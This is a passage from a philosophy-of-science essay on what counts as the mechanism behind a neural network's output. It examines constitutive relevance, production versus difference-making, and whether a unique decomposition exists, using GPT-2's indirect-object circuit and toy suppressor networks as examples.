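In the recording experiment, the researcher changes the names in the prompt and records what the head does. If the head is a name mover, it should attend to whichever name is the indirect object and write that name into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues' attention measurements fit this prediction.

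The silencing experiment is the ablation from the TransformerLens example. The head passes because ablating it lowers the average logit difference, but most of the behaviour remains.

In the stimulation experiment, the researcher saves the head's output on the sentence about John and Mary and inserts it into a run where the task is absent, such as a run on a sentence with three unrelated names. The head normally raises the score of "Mary" over "John" directly, so the insertion should push the scores in that direction, though later heads may change the size of the effect. GPT-2 may still prefer one of the names in the new sentence, because the rest of the network promotes those. The head would then pass the test if the process is defined as ending in a higher score for "Mary" than for "John", but fail if it is defined as ending in the answer "Mary". When many components share a behaviour,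 activating one of them will often shift the output without producing the whole behaviour.

Inserting the activity of some parts of the circuit would have less effect, because those parts depend on other components being in the right state. For example, the heads that turn the name movers away from "John" have nothing to act on in a sentence without names, so inserting their activity there should achieve little.

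Patching automatically satisfies the matching condition because it inserts a copy of the recorded activity. Multiplying an attention head's output by ten would be more like overstimulating a neuron.

Craver and colleagues developed betweenness for particular events and left extending it to general types for future work, but the published numbers for the head are averages over many prompts.

### A component that passes without carrying the signal

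Baumgartner and Casini object that "causally between" is ambiguous. If it means only that a component lies on some causal path from start to end, then recording plus either of the other experiments is enough, and the matching condition has no purpose. If it means that a continuous process must be able to run through the component, then all the experiments together are not enough.

They support the second claim with an invented system, in which a component P and another component Q both lie on paths from the input to the output. Q is active whenever the input is on. What P does, and whether it matters, depends on the background conditions:

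| Background | P is active | The output occurs | Experiment that P passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always | if P and Q are both active | Silencing P stops the output |
| B | only if someone stimulates it | if P is active | Stimulating P produces the output |
| C | if the input is on | if Q is active | Turning on the input activates P, and the output occurs |

P passes every experiment, and its activity matches throughout. Yet the input never affects the output through P, because the input can change P only in background C, where the output does not depend on P.

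Their remedy is to keep the background fixed, hold Q at the value it would have had without the input, turn the input on, and see whether the output changes. It never does, so no signal travels through P.

A clean-to-corrupted patch on two well-matched prompts already does almost exactly this, since only the patched component takes its value from the clean run. In backgrounds A and B, P's activity is the same in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. In C it differs, but the output ignores it. The counterexample is therefore a warning against combining a recording from one set of prompts with an ablation from another, and it does little damage to careful patching. (The patch would still miss P if P could only work together with Q, as in an AND gate.)

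### Parts that the experiments miss

Craver and colleagues present their experiments as sufficient to identify a part, but not necessary. People have two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood. Removing one may not change that concentration, although both were regulating it. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails the experiments for another reason. The bicycle won't go without it, but nobody can make the bicycle go by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change it.

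Baumgartner and Casini reply that a test with this many exceptions can't separate parts from non-parts. If a component fails the test, it may be irrelevant, or it may be another exception, like the kidney or the bracket. Craver originally aimed to say what makes a mechanistic explanation good, which is that it includes all the relevant parts and nothing else. A test that never excludes anything can't show that an explanation includes only relevant parts.

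The bracket is also a problem for betweenness, because pedalling has no effect on the bracket, and it is hard to see how the bracket could then be causally between pedalling and moving. If Craver and colleagues count every condition the process depends on as a component, then gravity and mild weather are components of cycling too. They could restrict the conditions to parts of the bicycle, but their revision dropped the requirement that a component be part of an acting system.

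A neural network has a clear boundary, but some components inside it can serve as fixed conditions for a behaviour, such as those that detect the grammar of a sentence about giving. Patching misses these components when the two prompts differ only in a name. If the researcher instead compares the sentence with unrelated text, the components' activity changes and they can pass the recording experiment. Whether a component counts as an active part or a fixed condition therefore depends partly on which inputs the researcher varies.

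### Whether constitution is still a separate relation

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the repair succeeds by giving up what made constitution distinctive, because it replaces the relation between a whole and its parts with one between earlier and later events. Drawing on experiments on nerve impulses, Şerban maintains that the matched experiments establish only causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. On this account, mechanistic explanations are valuable because they uncover complicated causal structure at several scales, and they don't need a separate relation of constitution.

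This seems right about the experiments, because everything they measure about the name mover head is either the prompt's effect on it or its effect on the output. The constitutive view then usefully requires interventionists to show both that the input affects a component and that the component affects the output, but it doesn't add another kind of fact for interventions to find.

Kistler draws a more drastic conclusion from the idea that a mechanism is just the chain between its start and end. Each link would be a smaller mechanism that we could replace with its own chain. Repeating this would leave one long chain of the most basic activities, and higher-level parts would become labels for stretches of it. In GPT-2, "name mover" would be a label for a long list of multiplications and additions. Kistler thinks this can't be right, because scientists manipulate and measure whole worms and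 single neurons as well as molecules. He proposes running causal experiments at each level, then working out which activities make up which others from where and when they happen. The second step is easy in a network, because the code specifies which operations belong to which head.

A related objection is that activities can run in parallel. Kistler directs it mainly at a different test, from Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), which requires an intervention that directly changes at most one activity at each lower level. The test rarely applies to real organisms, because a harsh touch, for example, sets off several kinds of sensory neuron at once. It would rarely apply to transformers either, since changing one word changes the input to all twelve heads in GPT-2's first layer. Kistler also objects that betweenness can only describe a simple chain, but Craver and colleagues compare the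 process to a rope of entwined fibres that may branch, rejoin and contain redundancies. Their definition of a part allows parallel activity, although such activity can make their experiments fail, as it does with the kidneys.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer to keep constitution separate from causation. Their No De-Coupling theory turns the fat-handed problem into a definition. Something is part of a behaviour if it belongs to a set of things inside the behaviour that meets two conditions: nothing can ever change the behaviour without changing at least one member of the set, and removing any member from the set would make that untrue. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps as members of different sets. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* (2020), had earlier argued that this theory describes neuroscientists' research on memory better than its rival does.

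This view doesn't look more selective when applied to a transformer. The logits are a sum of contributions, so changing the answer means changing at least one of them. A researcher can also alter any one contribution on its way to the logits while leaving the others alone, so none can be left out of the set. That would make almost every component a part of the mechanism.

### When nearly everything lies in between

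Betweenness has the same problem, because a change to the prompt reaches the output through almost all of GPT-2's attention heads and MLPs unless the numbers happen to cancel exactly. There are a few exceptions. GPT-2's heads attend only backwards, so nothing before the changed word can respond to it, and the last layer's output at positions before the final one can't affect the predicted next word because no later layer can move it to the final position.

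Biologists rarely face this problem, because their measurements are too noisy to detect very weak influences. But a researcher studying a neural network can repeat a run almost exactly and detect a difference of a millionth of a logit. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability as explanation through a complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs. If "complete" includes every component with any influence, the explanation will be almost as large as the network.

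If researchers count a component as a part only when its effect is large enough, which components qualify depends on how they measure the effect. The strongest name mover's direct contribution is about 84% of the average logit difference, but ablating the head removes only about 18%. With a threshold of 20%, the head would be part of the mechanism on the first measure but not on the second.

Thresholds are least reliable when a behaviour is widely distributed. If 100 components each contribute 0.5% of the behaviour, a 1% threshold would exclude them all, and with them half of the behaviour.

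One better way to shorten the list is to describe the behaviour more narrowly. Craver and colleagues point out that a worm has no mechanism in general, only mechanisms for particular things it does. If we ask why GPT-2 scores "Mary" higher than "John", instead of why it produces a name at all, we can exclude components that raise both names' scores equally. This restriction is principled because it follows from the question.

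Researchers can also apply a threshold to a whole circuit. They replace everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches the full network's, which is called faithfulness. A circuit that passes the threshold is a good approximation for some purpose. But the components outside it still had some influence, so the threshold reflects how much detail the researcher wants, not where the mechanism ends.

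### How researchers look for parts

The matched experiments also require researchers to have already picked out a component to test. *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, a book chapter on how scientists confirm such hypotheses, observes that real studies rely on other evidence too. Neuroscientists studying how monkeys feel a vibration on the skin recorded from the monkeys' neurons, but also asked human subjects to report what they felt. The second experiment did not measure a part, so it has no role in the matched experiments. The chapter suggests that scientists instead infer whichever hypothesis best explains all their results. Williams and colleagues likewise urge interpretability researchers to use behavioural data when they propose mechanisms.

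Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. They describe three strategies. Decomposition breaks a capacity into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned.

Their main example is research by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and used these images to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families. They found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back towards the input. Early neurons detect small patches of edge, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and others combine those into full curves. The circuit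 has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

The researchers then checked whether the neurons detect curves in general or only certain curved objects. The neurons responded to artificial curves regardless of colour or fill. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed design, and the new network responded much as the original did.

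The hand-built copy is good evidence because it tests the organisation of all the parts together, which the matched experiments don't do. It shows that the proposed organisation is enough to detect curves, but ruling out contributions from anything else in InceptionV1 would require silencing parts of the original network.

Kästner and Crook think finding a mechanism's parts is worthwhile because knowing them helps to predict new behaviour. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing hadn't revealed this, but researchers found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake.

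Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies the same strategies to a language model studied by Anthropic. Single neurons were poor candidates for the mechanism's parts, since many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. The autoencoder decomposed the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Activating a feature also changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

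Rabiza also considers whether a network is a mechanism at all. Its "neurons" are usually entries in large tables of numbers, with no physical part corresponding to each, while some philosophers require a complete mechanistic explanation to include physical structure. Rabiza answers that we can treat the network as a functional mechanism, whose parts have roles in a computation that different hardware could carry out. This is reasonable for most purposes, since explaining why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" rarely depends on which chip it ran on.

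The sparse autoencoder raises a harder problem for the constitutive view. The researchers could choose how many features it learned, and a larger number divided the layer more finely. The matched experiments could test any of these features, but if a feature passed, that wouldn't show the researchers had chosen the right number.

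## The view that generation is more than making a difference

Craver and colleagues treat responses to interventions as evidence that one thing produced another. Defenders of the generative view think this evidence is misleading in a whole class of cases, because an output can depend on a component that did nothing to produce it. If they are right, a researcher could measure a component's effect perfectly and still be wrong about what produced the output.

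### Dependence and production

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A. A produces B if A helps to generate B or bring it about. The two relations usually hold together, so people rarely have to tell them apart.

They separate in Hall's story of a bombing raid. Suzy is flying a bomber to its target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy spots an enemy plane and shoots it down, hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never finds out. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot. But nothing passes from the shot to Suzy, her plane or her bombs. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. (Production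 without dependence is also possible, when a backup stands ready to do the same job.)

Hall considers five principles about causes:

- **Dependence:** if one event would not have happened without another, separate event, the second is a cause of the first.
- **Omissions:** the failure of something to happen can be a cause or an effect.
- **Transitivity:** a cause of a cause of an event is itself a cause of the event.
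- **Locality:** a chain of intermediate causes, unbroken in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness:** what causes what within a process depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on its surroundings.

Each principle is plausible, but Billy's shot shows that they can't all be true of one relation. No unbroken chain connects the shot to the bombing, so if the shot is a cause, Locality is false.

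Intrinsicness fails as well. Suppose the enemy pilot's base had been planning to call him home instead of ordering an attack. Billy and Suzy could have done exactly the same things, but the bombing would no longer have depended on the shot. Whether it depends on the shot is therefore determined partly by what officers at a distant base intended.

The enemy pilot was in the air that day because his alarm clock had woken him. Billy would not have fired if the pilot had overslept, and the bombing would have failed if Billy had not fired. By Transitivity, the alarm clock would then have helped to cause the bombing, which is absurd, since it only created the threat that Billy removed.

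Hall keeps all five principles by holding that the first two are true of dependence and the last three of production. He admits that he has no positive argument for this exact division, and offers it as a working hypothesis.

He also thinks the relations answer different questions. Suzy's flight helps answer what led up to the bombing, and Billy's part helps answer why it succeeded when an enemy fighter was nearby. Dependence is usually what matters for decisions. A poor player who wants the team to win should stay on the bench, even though they could help produce the win only by playing. By the same reasoning, a researcher who wants only to change a model's answer, not explain it, needs to know what the answer depends on but not what produces it.

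### Productive activities

Peter Machamer and Jim Bogen try to explain production in terms of activities, the particular things that parts of a mechanism do to bring about a result, such as pumping, binding or pulling. In *Causally productive activities*, Bogen (2008) takes the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that we understand the general word "cause" only through specific words like "scrape" and "burn". On this view, the wind caused the tent to collapse if it blew the tent down, and we don't need a general theory of causes to explain why blowing something down counts as causing its collapse.

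Bogen applies this to a well-known puzzle. John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. An interventionist says that the pills are not the cause because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. Bogen thinks we can explain why the pills are not the cause without considering what would have happened without them. The pills work by suppressing the release of eggs, among other things, and John Jones has no eggs to release.

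The generative view is at its most persuasive here, and the point also applies to networks. The gender neuron from the subject–verb example makes no difference to the verb because it has no outgoing connections. How the network is built seems to explain why changing the neuron would not change the verb.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two common complaints about activities. Their defenders say nothing deeper about what an activity is, and they don't explain which activities are relevant to a given effect. For example, the pills do many things in John Jones's body, including dissolving in his stomach. Bogen accepts that there is no informative general test for relevance and says we have to settle each case by finding out how the things involved behave. Rival theories have gaps too. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a recent survey, concludes that none of the main accounts can fully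 reduce causation to something else.

Bogen argued in *Analysing causality* (2004) that when a system is governed by chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened without the cause. This objection hardly applies here, because a network with fixed weights computes the same logits for a given prompt every time, apart from rounding. Chance enters only when software picks a word from the resulting probabilities.

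### What happened and what would have happened

Jonathan Waskan defends a related idea, which Woodward quotes at length to answer it. Waskan says causal claims concern "what actually happens rather than … what would happen". In his view, someone who says that one thing causes another is saying that some mechanism connects them, even if the speaker doesn't know which.

Waskan's example is how the brain starts a movement. The substantia nigra, a region deep in the brain, holds back the triggers for familiar movements. When someone raises an arm, the striatum, another region, inhibits part of the substantia nigra, which releases one trigger. Anyone who understands this can infer that damage to the striatum will make movements hard to start. A doctor could reach the same conclusion by noticing that the damage and the difficulty occur together, but Waskan calls that justification superficial,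 and knowing the mechanism seems to be a different kind of knowledge.

Woodward replies that something can be physically connected to an outcome without making a difference to it. Suppose a player chalks a cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. Some chalk travels from the cue to the cue ball and on to the eight ball, so an unbroken physical process connects the chalk to the eight ball's fall. But the eight ball would have gone in without the chalk. To say which features of the process mattered, we have to ask what would have happened if they had been different.

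The same is true of the brain. Neuroscientists distinguish anatomical connections from functional ones because they can know that two regions are joined without knowing how activity in one affects the other. The researcher whose work Waskan uses as an example relied on lesions and recordings to find out how.

Woodward accepts that people also have a sense of causation that doesn't track dependence. In an experiment by Schlottmann and Shanks, people watched one object run into another. Whether the collision looked like the cause depended on how promptly the second object moved, and not at all on whether it was just as likely to move without a collision. But when the same people were asked how necessary the collision was, their answers depended mostly on whether the object was just as likely to move without one.

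He proposes that a mechanism gives difference-making information organised in space and time. For example, if a chemical is an intermediate step in a reaction, it should turn up between the first step and the last. Describing the mechanism in finer detail adds more of this information, but never reaches a level where "what actually happened" replaces it.

Waskan's example also raises a problem for his own view. The striatum starts a movement by inhibiting something that was inhibiting the movement, which is double prevention. If double prevention is not production, a standard explanation of how the brain produces movement includes a step that is not production.

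### What production could mean in a network

According to Phil Dowe's theory of production, causes transmit conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. Nothing like this happens in a network's computation. When an attention head writes a number into the residual stream, later components can all read it without using it up. The chips do move electric charge, but the same network could run on different chips, or be worked out on paper, with the same steps from prompt to answer.

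A better candidate is the chain of values that components actually read, transformed and wrote during a run. A component helped produce an output if it wrote a value, a later component read that value and used it to write another, and so on up to the answer's logit. A name mover does this in one step when it adds to the logit of "Mary".

This definition satisfies Hall's three principles for production fairly well. No component can respond to a value it doesn't read, so the chain has no gaps. Two chains that meet form a longer one. Whether one thing produced another depends only on the process itself, provided the process includes the weights as well as the values.

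But the definition has a problem like the one in the chalk example. If one head adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", it helps to produce Mary's score but doesn't affect whether "Mary" beats "John". To exclude that head, a researcher has to ask what difference it made. So production in this sense can add to difference-making but can't replace it.

### A component that works by silencing another

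GPT-2 has heads that normally lower the right name's score. A component that kept such a head quiet would raise the score without adding anything to it. In a minimal version, component $b$ writes 5 to the answer's logit, a suppressor $s$ subtracts 4 when it is on, and component $a$ switches the suppressor off:

$$\text{logit} = 5 - 4s, \qquad s = 1 - a$$

When $a$ is 1, $s$ is 0 and the logit is 5. When $a$ is 0, $s$ is 1 and the logit is 1. Component $a$ therefore makes a difference of 4, although it writes nothing to the answer. It corresponds to Billy, $s$ to the enemy pilot and $b$ to Suzy.

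An interventionist says that $a$ is a cause of the high logit because switching it off lowers the logit from 5 to 1. The suppressor and $b$ are causes too. Once we know both equations, we know that $a$ acts through $s$, and there is nothing more to find out.

On the constitutive view, the answer depends on how the components respond to the prompt. Suppose the task switches $a$ on, an unrelated prompt leaves it off, and $b$ writes 5 on both prompts. Then $a$ passes all of Craver and colleagues' experiments, because the task activates it, silencing it lowers the logit, and stimulating it during the unrelated prompt raises the logit from 1 to 5. Silencing $b$ lowers the logit to 0, but the task doesn't activate $b$, so it remains undecided whether $b$ belongs to the mechanism.

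The generative view leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Component $b$ wrote the entire 5, and neither the suppressor nor $a$ contributed anything, even though the answer depended on $a$.

Hall's analysis of production reaches the same verdict, but only after a revision. The first version picks out the smallest set of events at a given moment that would have been enough for the effect if nothing else had been happening. Suppose $a$ and $b$ run before $s$. At that moment the smallest set contains both, because $b$ alone would leave the suppressor on. Hall saw that his analysis could count a preventer like $a$ as a producer, so he added a requirement that tracing the effect back through later steps must lead to the same set. After $s$ has run, the only relevant event is $b$'s 5, which leads back to $b$ alone, so $a$ no longer qualifies as a producer because the two sets differ.

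Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, divides the cases differently, arguing that "interrupting" double prevention is causation and "blocking" is not. Pulling a gun's trigger plainly causes the shot. It counts as interrupting because it moves a catch that was already preventing the gun from firing by holding back a spring. Billy's shot counts only as blocking because the pilot it stopped had not yet interfered with Suzy. *E. coli*'s response to lactose is interrupting, so Skow agrees with Woodward that it is causation.

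By Skow's test, $a$ is not a cause, because it switches $s$ off before $s$ has subtracted anything. But suppose $s$ had been suppressing the answer while the model wrote several earlier words, and $a$ then became active. Skow would presumably call $a$ a cause of the answer, even though the final calculation is the same as before. The test may suit cases involving guns, but it's hard to see why those earlier words should affect how the network generated this one.

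### Whether a zero is an absence

Hall's verdict on $a$ holds only if the suppressor's zero counts as nothing happening. If zero is a value like any other, the events after $s$ has run include both $b$'s 5 and the suppressor's 0, which can be traced back to $a$. The two sets then match, and $a$ is a producer after all.

There is good reason to treat an enemy pilot's failure to attack as an absence, since it is hard to say where in the sky the failure took place. But the suppressor's zero has a definite place in the network, which computes it, stores it and adds it to the total like any other number.

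Ordinary arithmetic makes the verdict look weaker still. The path from $a$ to the logit has two negative weights, −1 and −4, and their product is +4. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$\text{logit} = 5 - 4(1 - a) = 1 + 4a$$

In this form, $a$ supplies 4 of the 5. A defender of the generative view can object that the network didn't perform this calculation. But we can build one that very nearly does by moving a constant of 4 from $b$'s output to the suppressor's:

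| Network | State of $a$ | $b$ writes | $s$ writes | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | on | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Original | off | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Constant moved | on | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Constant moved | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second network, switching $a$ on makes $s$ write 4 to the answer, so on any view $a$ helps to produce the answer. Yet $a$ has the same effect along the same path in both networks, which differ only in which state of $s$ is assigned the number zero.

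Researchers face the same choice when they decide how to ablate. If $a$ is on for half of all prompts, the suppressor's average contribution is −2. When $a$ is on, the suppressor contributes 0, so setting its contribution to zero changes nothing. Setting it to the average lowers the logit from 5 to 3, because 0 is 2 more than the average.

The arithmetic also applies to the alarm clock example. Let a component $x$ switch on both the threat and the protection, so that $a = x$ and $s = x - a$. The logit depends on $a$ if $x$ stays on, and $a$ depends on $x$, but the logit is 5 whatever $x$ is, because the two paths from $x$ contribute −4 and +4 and cancel. Hall needed a separate relation of production to avoid counting the alarm clock as a cause of the bombing, but here adding up the paths is enough.

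An interventionist can also reproduce the generative verdict. In *Productive causation and compositionality*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas study why people say that Suzy's throw "caused" a bottle to break, while Billy, who could have caught the rock, "allowed" it. The breaking depends on both of them, but the bottle would still have broken if Billy had not been there. Their experiments show that facts of this kind influence people's causal judgments. Similarly, in the original network, deleting the suppressor leaves the logit at 5 when $a$ is on, while deleting $b$ leaves it at 0. After the constant is moved, however, deleting the suppressor leaves the logit at 1, so this test, too, depends on the choice of zero.

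Some zeros are less arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output exactly zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If $s$ is such a neuron, with $s = \max(0,\, 1 - a)$, and $a$ is 3, then $a$ could fall to 1 without any effect on the answer. Calling the suppressor "off" then describes something real about the network, although the suppressor would turn back on if $a$ fell below 1.

Hall responds to these difficulties by describing a device that fires when it receives two signals. Seen from outside, both signals help to produce the firing, but inside the device one of them works only by stopping an inhibitor. Hall says that either description can be correct, depending on the level of detail we choose. That is a reasonable view of the word "produce", but accepting it is a serious concession for anyone hoping to find the one set of components that generated an output.

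Woodward's reply is therefore stronger for networks than for billiard balls. A record of the original run shows only that $b$ wrote 5, $s$ wrote 0 and the total was 5. To describe how the network reached that total, we have to add that it multiplies $s$ by −4, which is a rule about every value $s$ could have had. The generative view is right that a measured effect of 4 leaves out the route and the values in the actual run. But the rules and the values together seem to supply everything the view requires, without a further relation of production.

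### Relevance, role and organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, base advice for researchers on a similar distinction. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the mechanism's organisation is how these roles depend on one another. Evidence that a component is relevant doesn't establish its role, partly because an intervention can also disturb whatever lies downstream, as suddenly silencing a song region does in zebra finches.

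Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what it is supposed to do and predicting which downstream quantities will and will not change. In the example, the effect of 4 fits two roles, because $a$ might write 4 directly to the answer or silence the suppressor $s$. To distinguish them, the researcher can hold $s$ at 0 and switch $a$ off. If $a$ works only through $s$, the logit will stay at 5. If $a$ writes to the answer directly, the logit will fall.

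Identifying how components are organised requires combining interventions. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has planned, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. They concluded that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown this. The procedure requires only evidence that interventionists accept, so it makes interventions more informative without supporting the view that generation is more than making a difference.

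Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for something closer to a generative explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they require a causal-mechanistic explanation to go step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), contrasts this kind of step-by-step account with correlations and general laws.

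They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which is the extent to which an explanation's intermediate values at each layer match the model's own. The formula $1 + 4a$ is behaviourally faithful to the original network, since it gives the right logit whether $a$ is on or off, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because it leaves out the suppressor and puts 1 where the network has 5.

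The two equations $s = 1 - a$ and $\text{logit} = 5 - 4s$, by contrast, match every step that matters here. It is less clear whether they describe an unbroken causal chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite both Salmon and Woodward in support of their requirement, but a suppressor that writes nothing would be a gap in the chain on Salmon's account, which requires physical transmission, and a link on Woodward's.

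## The view that no single basis exists to be found

A step-by-step explanation needs a list of the parts that carry out the steps. Researchers can stipulate the parts of a made-up example, but with GPT-2 they must choose whether to divide it into layers, heads, neurons or directions, and they can regroup any of these. On the fourth view, an output has a generative basis only relative to such a choice, so there is no single basis to find.

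Two separate arguments support this view. One is that no known rule picks out the right way to divide a system. The other is that researchers keep finding quite different circuits that do the same job.

### Quarter-neurons

*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that philosophers of mechanism have never said which divisions into parts are acceptable. The main example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitters from one end when neurotransmitters reach the other. In the textbook explanation, the incoming neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell's membrane, which open and let sodium in. The sodium opens more channels further along, until calcium enters at the far end and the cell releases its own neurotransmitters.

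A rival explanation cuts the cell crosswise into four chunks. The neurotransmitters change the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases its contents. The chunks do affect one another in this way, but nobody would accept this as a good explanation. Franklin-Hall calls this a carving error and asks which rule excludes it.

Craver proposed that a real component should be detectable by several independent methods, allow researchers to change other things by manipulating it, exist under normal conditions, and have stable properties. Quarter-neurons easily meet the first three requirements. They also meet the fourth, even though almost any internal change alters them, because a part only needs to keep the properties that underlie the behaviour, and a quarter-neuron goes on passing the signal along for as long as the whole cell does. Requiring parts to be as stable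 as possible would exclude quarter-neurons, but it would also exclude proteins and membranes, leaving only basic physics.

Quarter-neurons also pass the test of mutual manipulability, because changing one changes what the cell does, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitters changes each quarter.

The same can be done with GPT-2 small. Its twelve layers divide into four blocks of three, and each block responds to the prompt and affects the answer. A researcher could retrain one block's weights while leaving the others alone, so the blocks meet Woodward's requirement of independent change. This division gives a correct but almost useless causal account, in which the first block changes the second, the second changes the third, the third changes the fourth, and the fourth produces "Mary".

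Franklin-Hall considers a stability rule that requires a part's relevant properties to persist in all conditions where the behaviour does, but notes that a system with redundant subsystems can keep working when any one of them fails. Distributed behaviours can have this redundancy. GPT-2, for example, still usually answers "Mary" without its strongest name mover. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude that name mover but admit the four blocks.

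Mechanists could instead accept whatever parts scientists normally use. Franklin-Hall replies that this turns a theory of explanation into a report of what scientists do. This approach would also give interpretability researchers little guidance, since they have moved from neurons to attention heads to learned features and still disagree about which to use.

None of this proves that systems lack a correct division. Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanists' account is incomplete, and someone may yet supply the missing rule.

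### When several decompositions are harmless

Williams and colleagues question whether interpretability researchers should expect such a rule. A sparse autoencoder divides a layer more finely when it learns more features, and researchers often treat this "feature splitting" as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting is a problem only if a unique set of true features exists.

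Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different purposes. They compare networks with organisms, which biologists study at many levels. One scientist treats a neuron's firing as a single step, another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the real one. Similarly, a decomposition that helps researchers control a network's outputs might not be the best one for detecting deception.

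Pluralism is convincing for descriptions at different levels of detail. A neuron's firing consists of events in its ion channels, so a true account of the firing can't conflict with a true account of the channels. But pluralism about levels gives no reason to accept two accounts at the same level that disagree about which components produced the behaviour, or about what those components computed.

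In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore looked directly for explanations that conflict. They count two explanations as incompatible if both serve the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough for a computer to list all its possible circuits.

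They first searched for circuits by running each candidate as a separate network, without the neurons and connections outside it, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for groups of neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

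A single neuron can have more than one correct reading. Suppose its activity is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 counts as "on", it computes AND. These readings conflict only because the method allows one gate per neuron, and the description "this neuron adds its inputs" covers both. Some of the 45,543 explanations may therefore be different simplifications of one computation. The explanations are far simpler than the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, so the problem doesn't depend on complex maps.

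Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

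They suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. For those who do, choosing the simplest explanation is a poor solution, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different account. A better proposal is to require researchers to justify leaving components out of an explanation. The circuit search did not require this, since it tested only whether the remaining neurons could give the right answers by themselves.

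### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same variety in a language model. They represent GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,500 edges, each connecting one component to another. Their search learns which edges to keep so that the circuit performs the task when everything else is set to zero, and the rest of the network fails without the circuit. After finding one circuit, they search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

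On the indirect-object task, this produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tests, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%. The circuits share many more components than edges, so they partly connect the same components in different ways.

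Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are present and active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become important only after an ablation. One of their results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although the second circuit was intact except for the 96 edges it shares with the first. Either those edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is removed. Either way, GPT-2 does not contain two independent mechanisms running at the same time.

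Repeating the search 20 times gave circuits that used 7,382 edges in total, only 11 of which appeared in all 20. This small overlap still suggests a common core, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and these 11 alone achieve over 90% accuracy.

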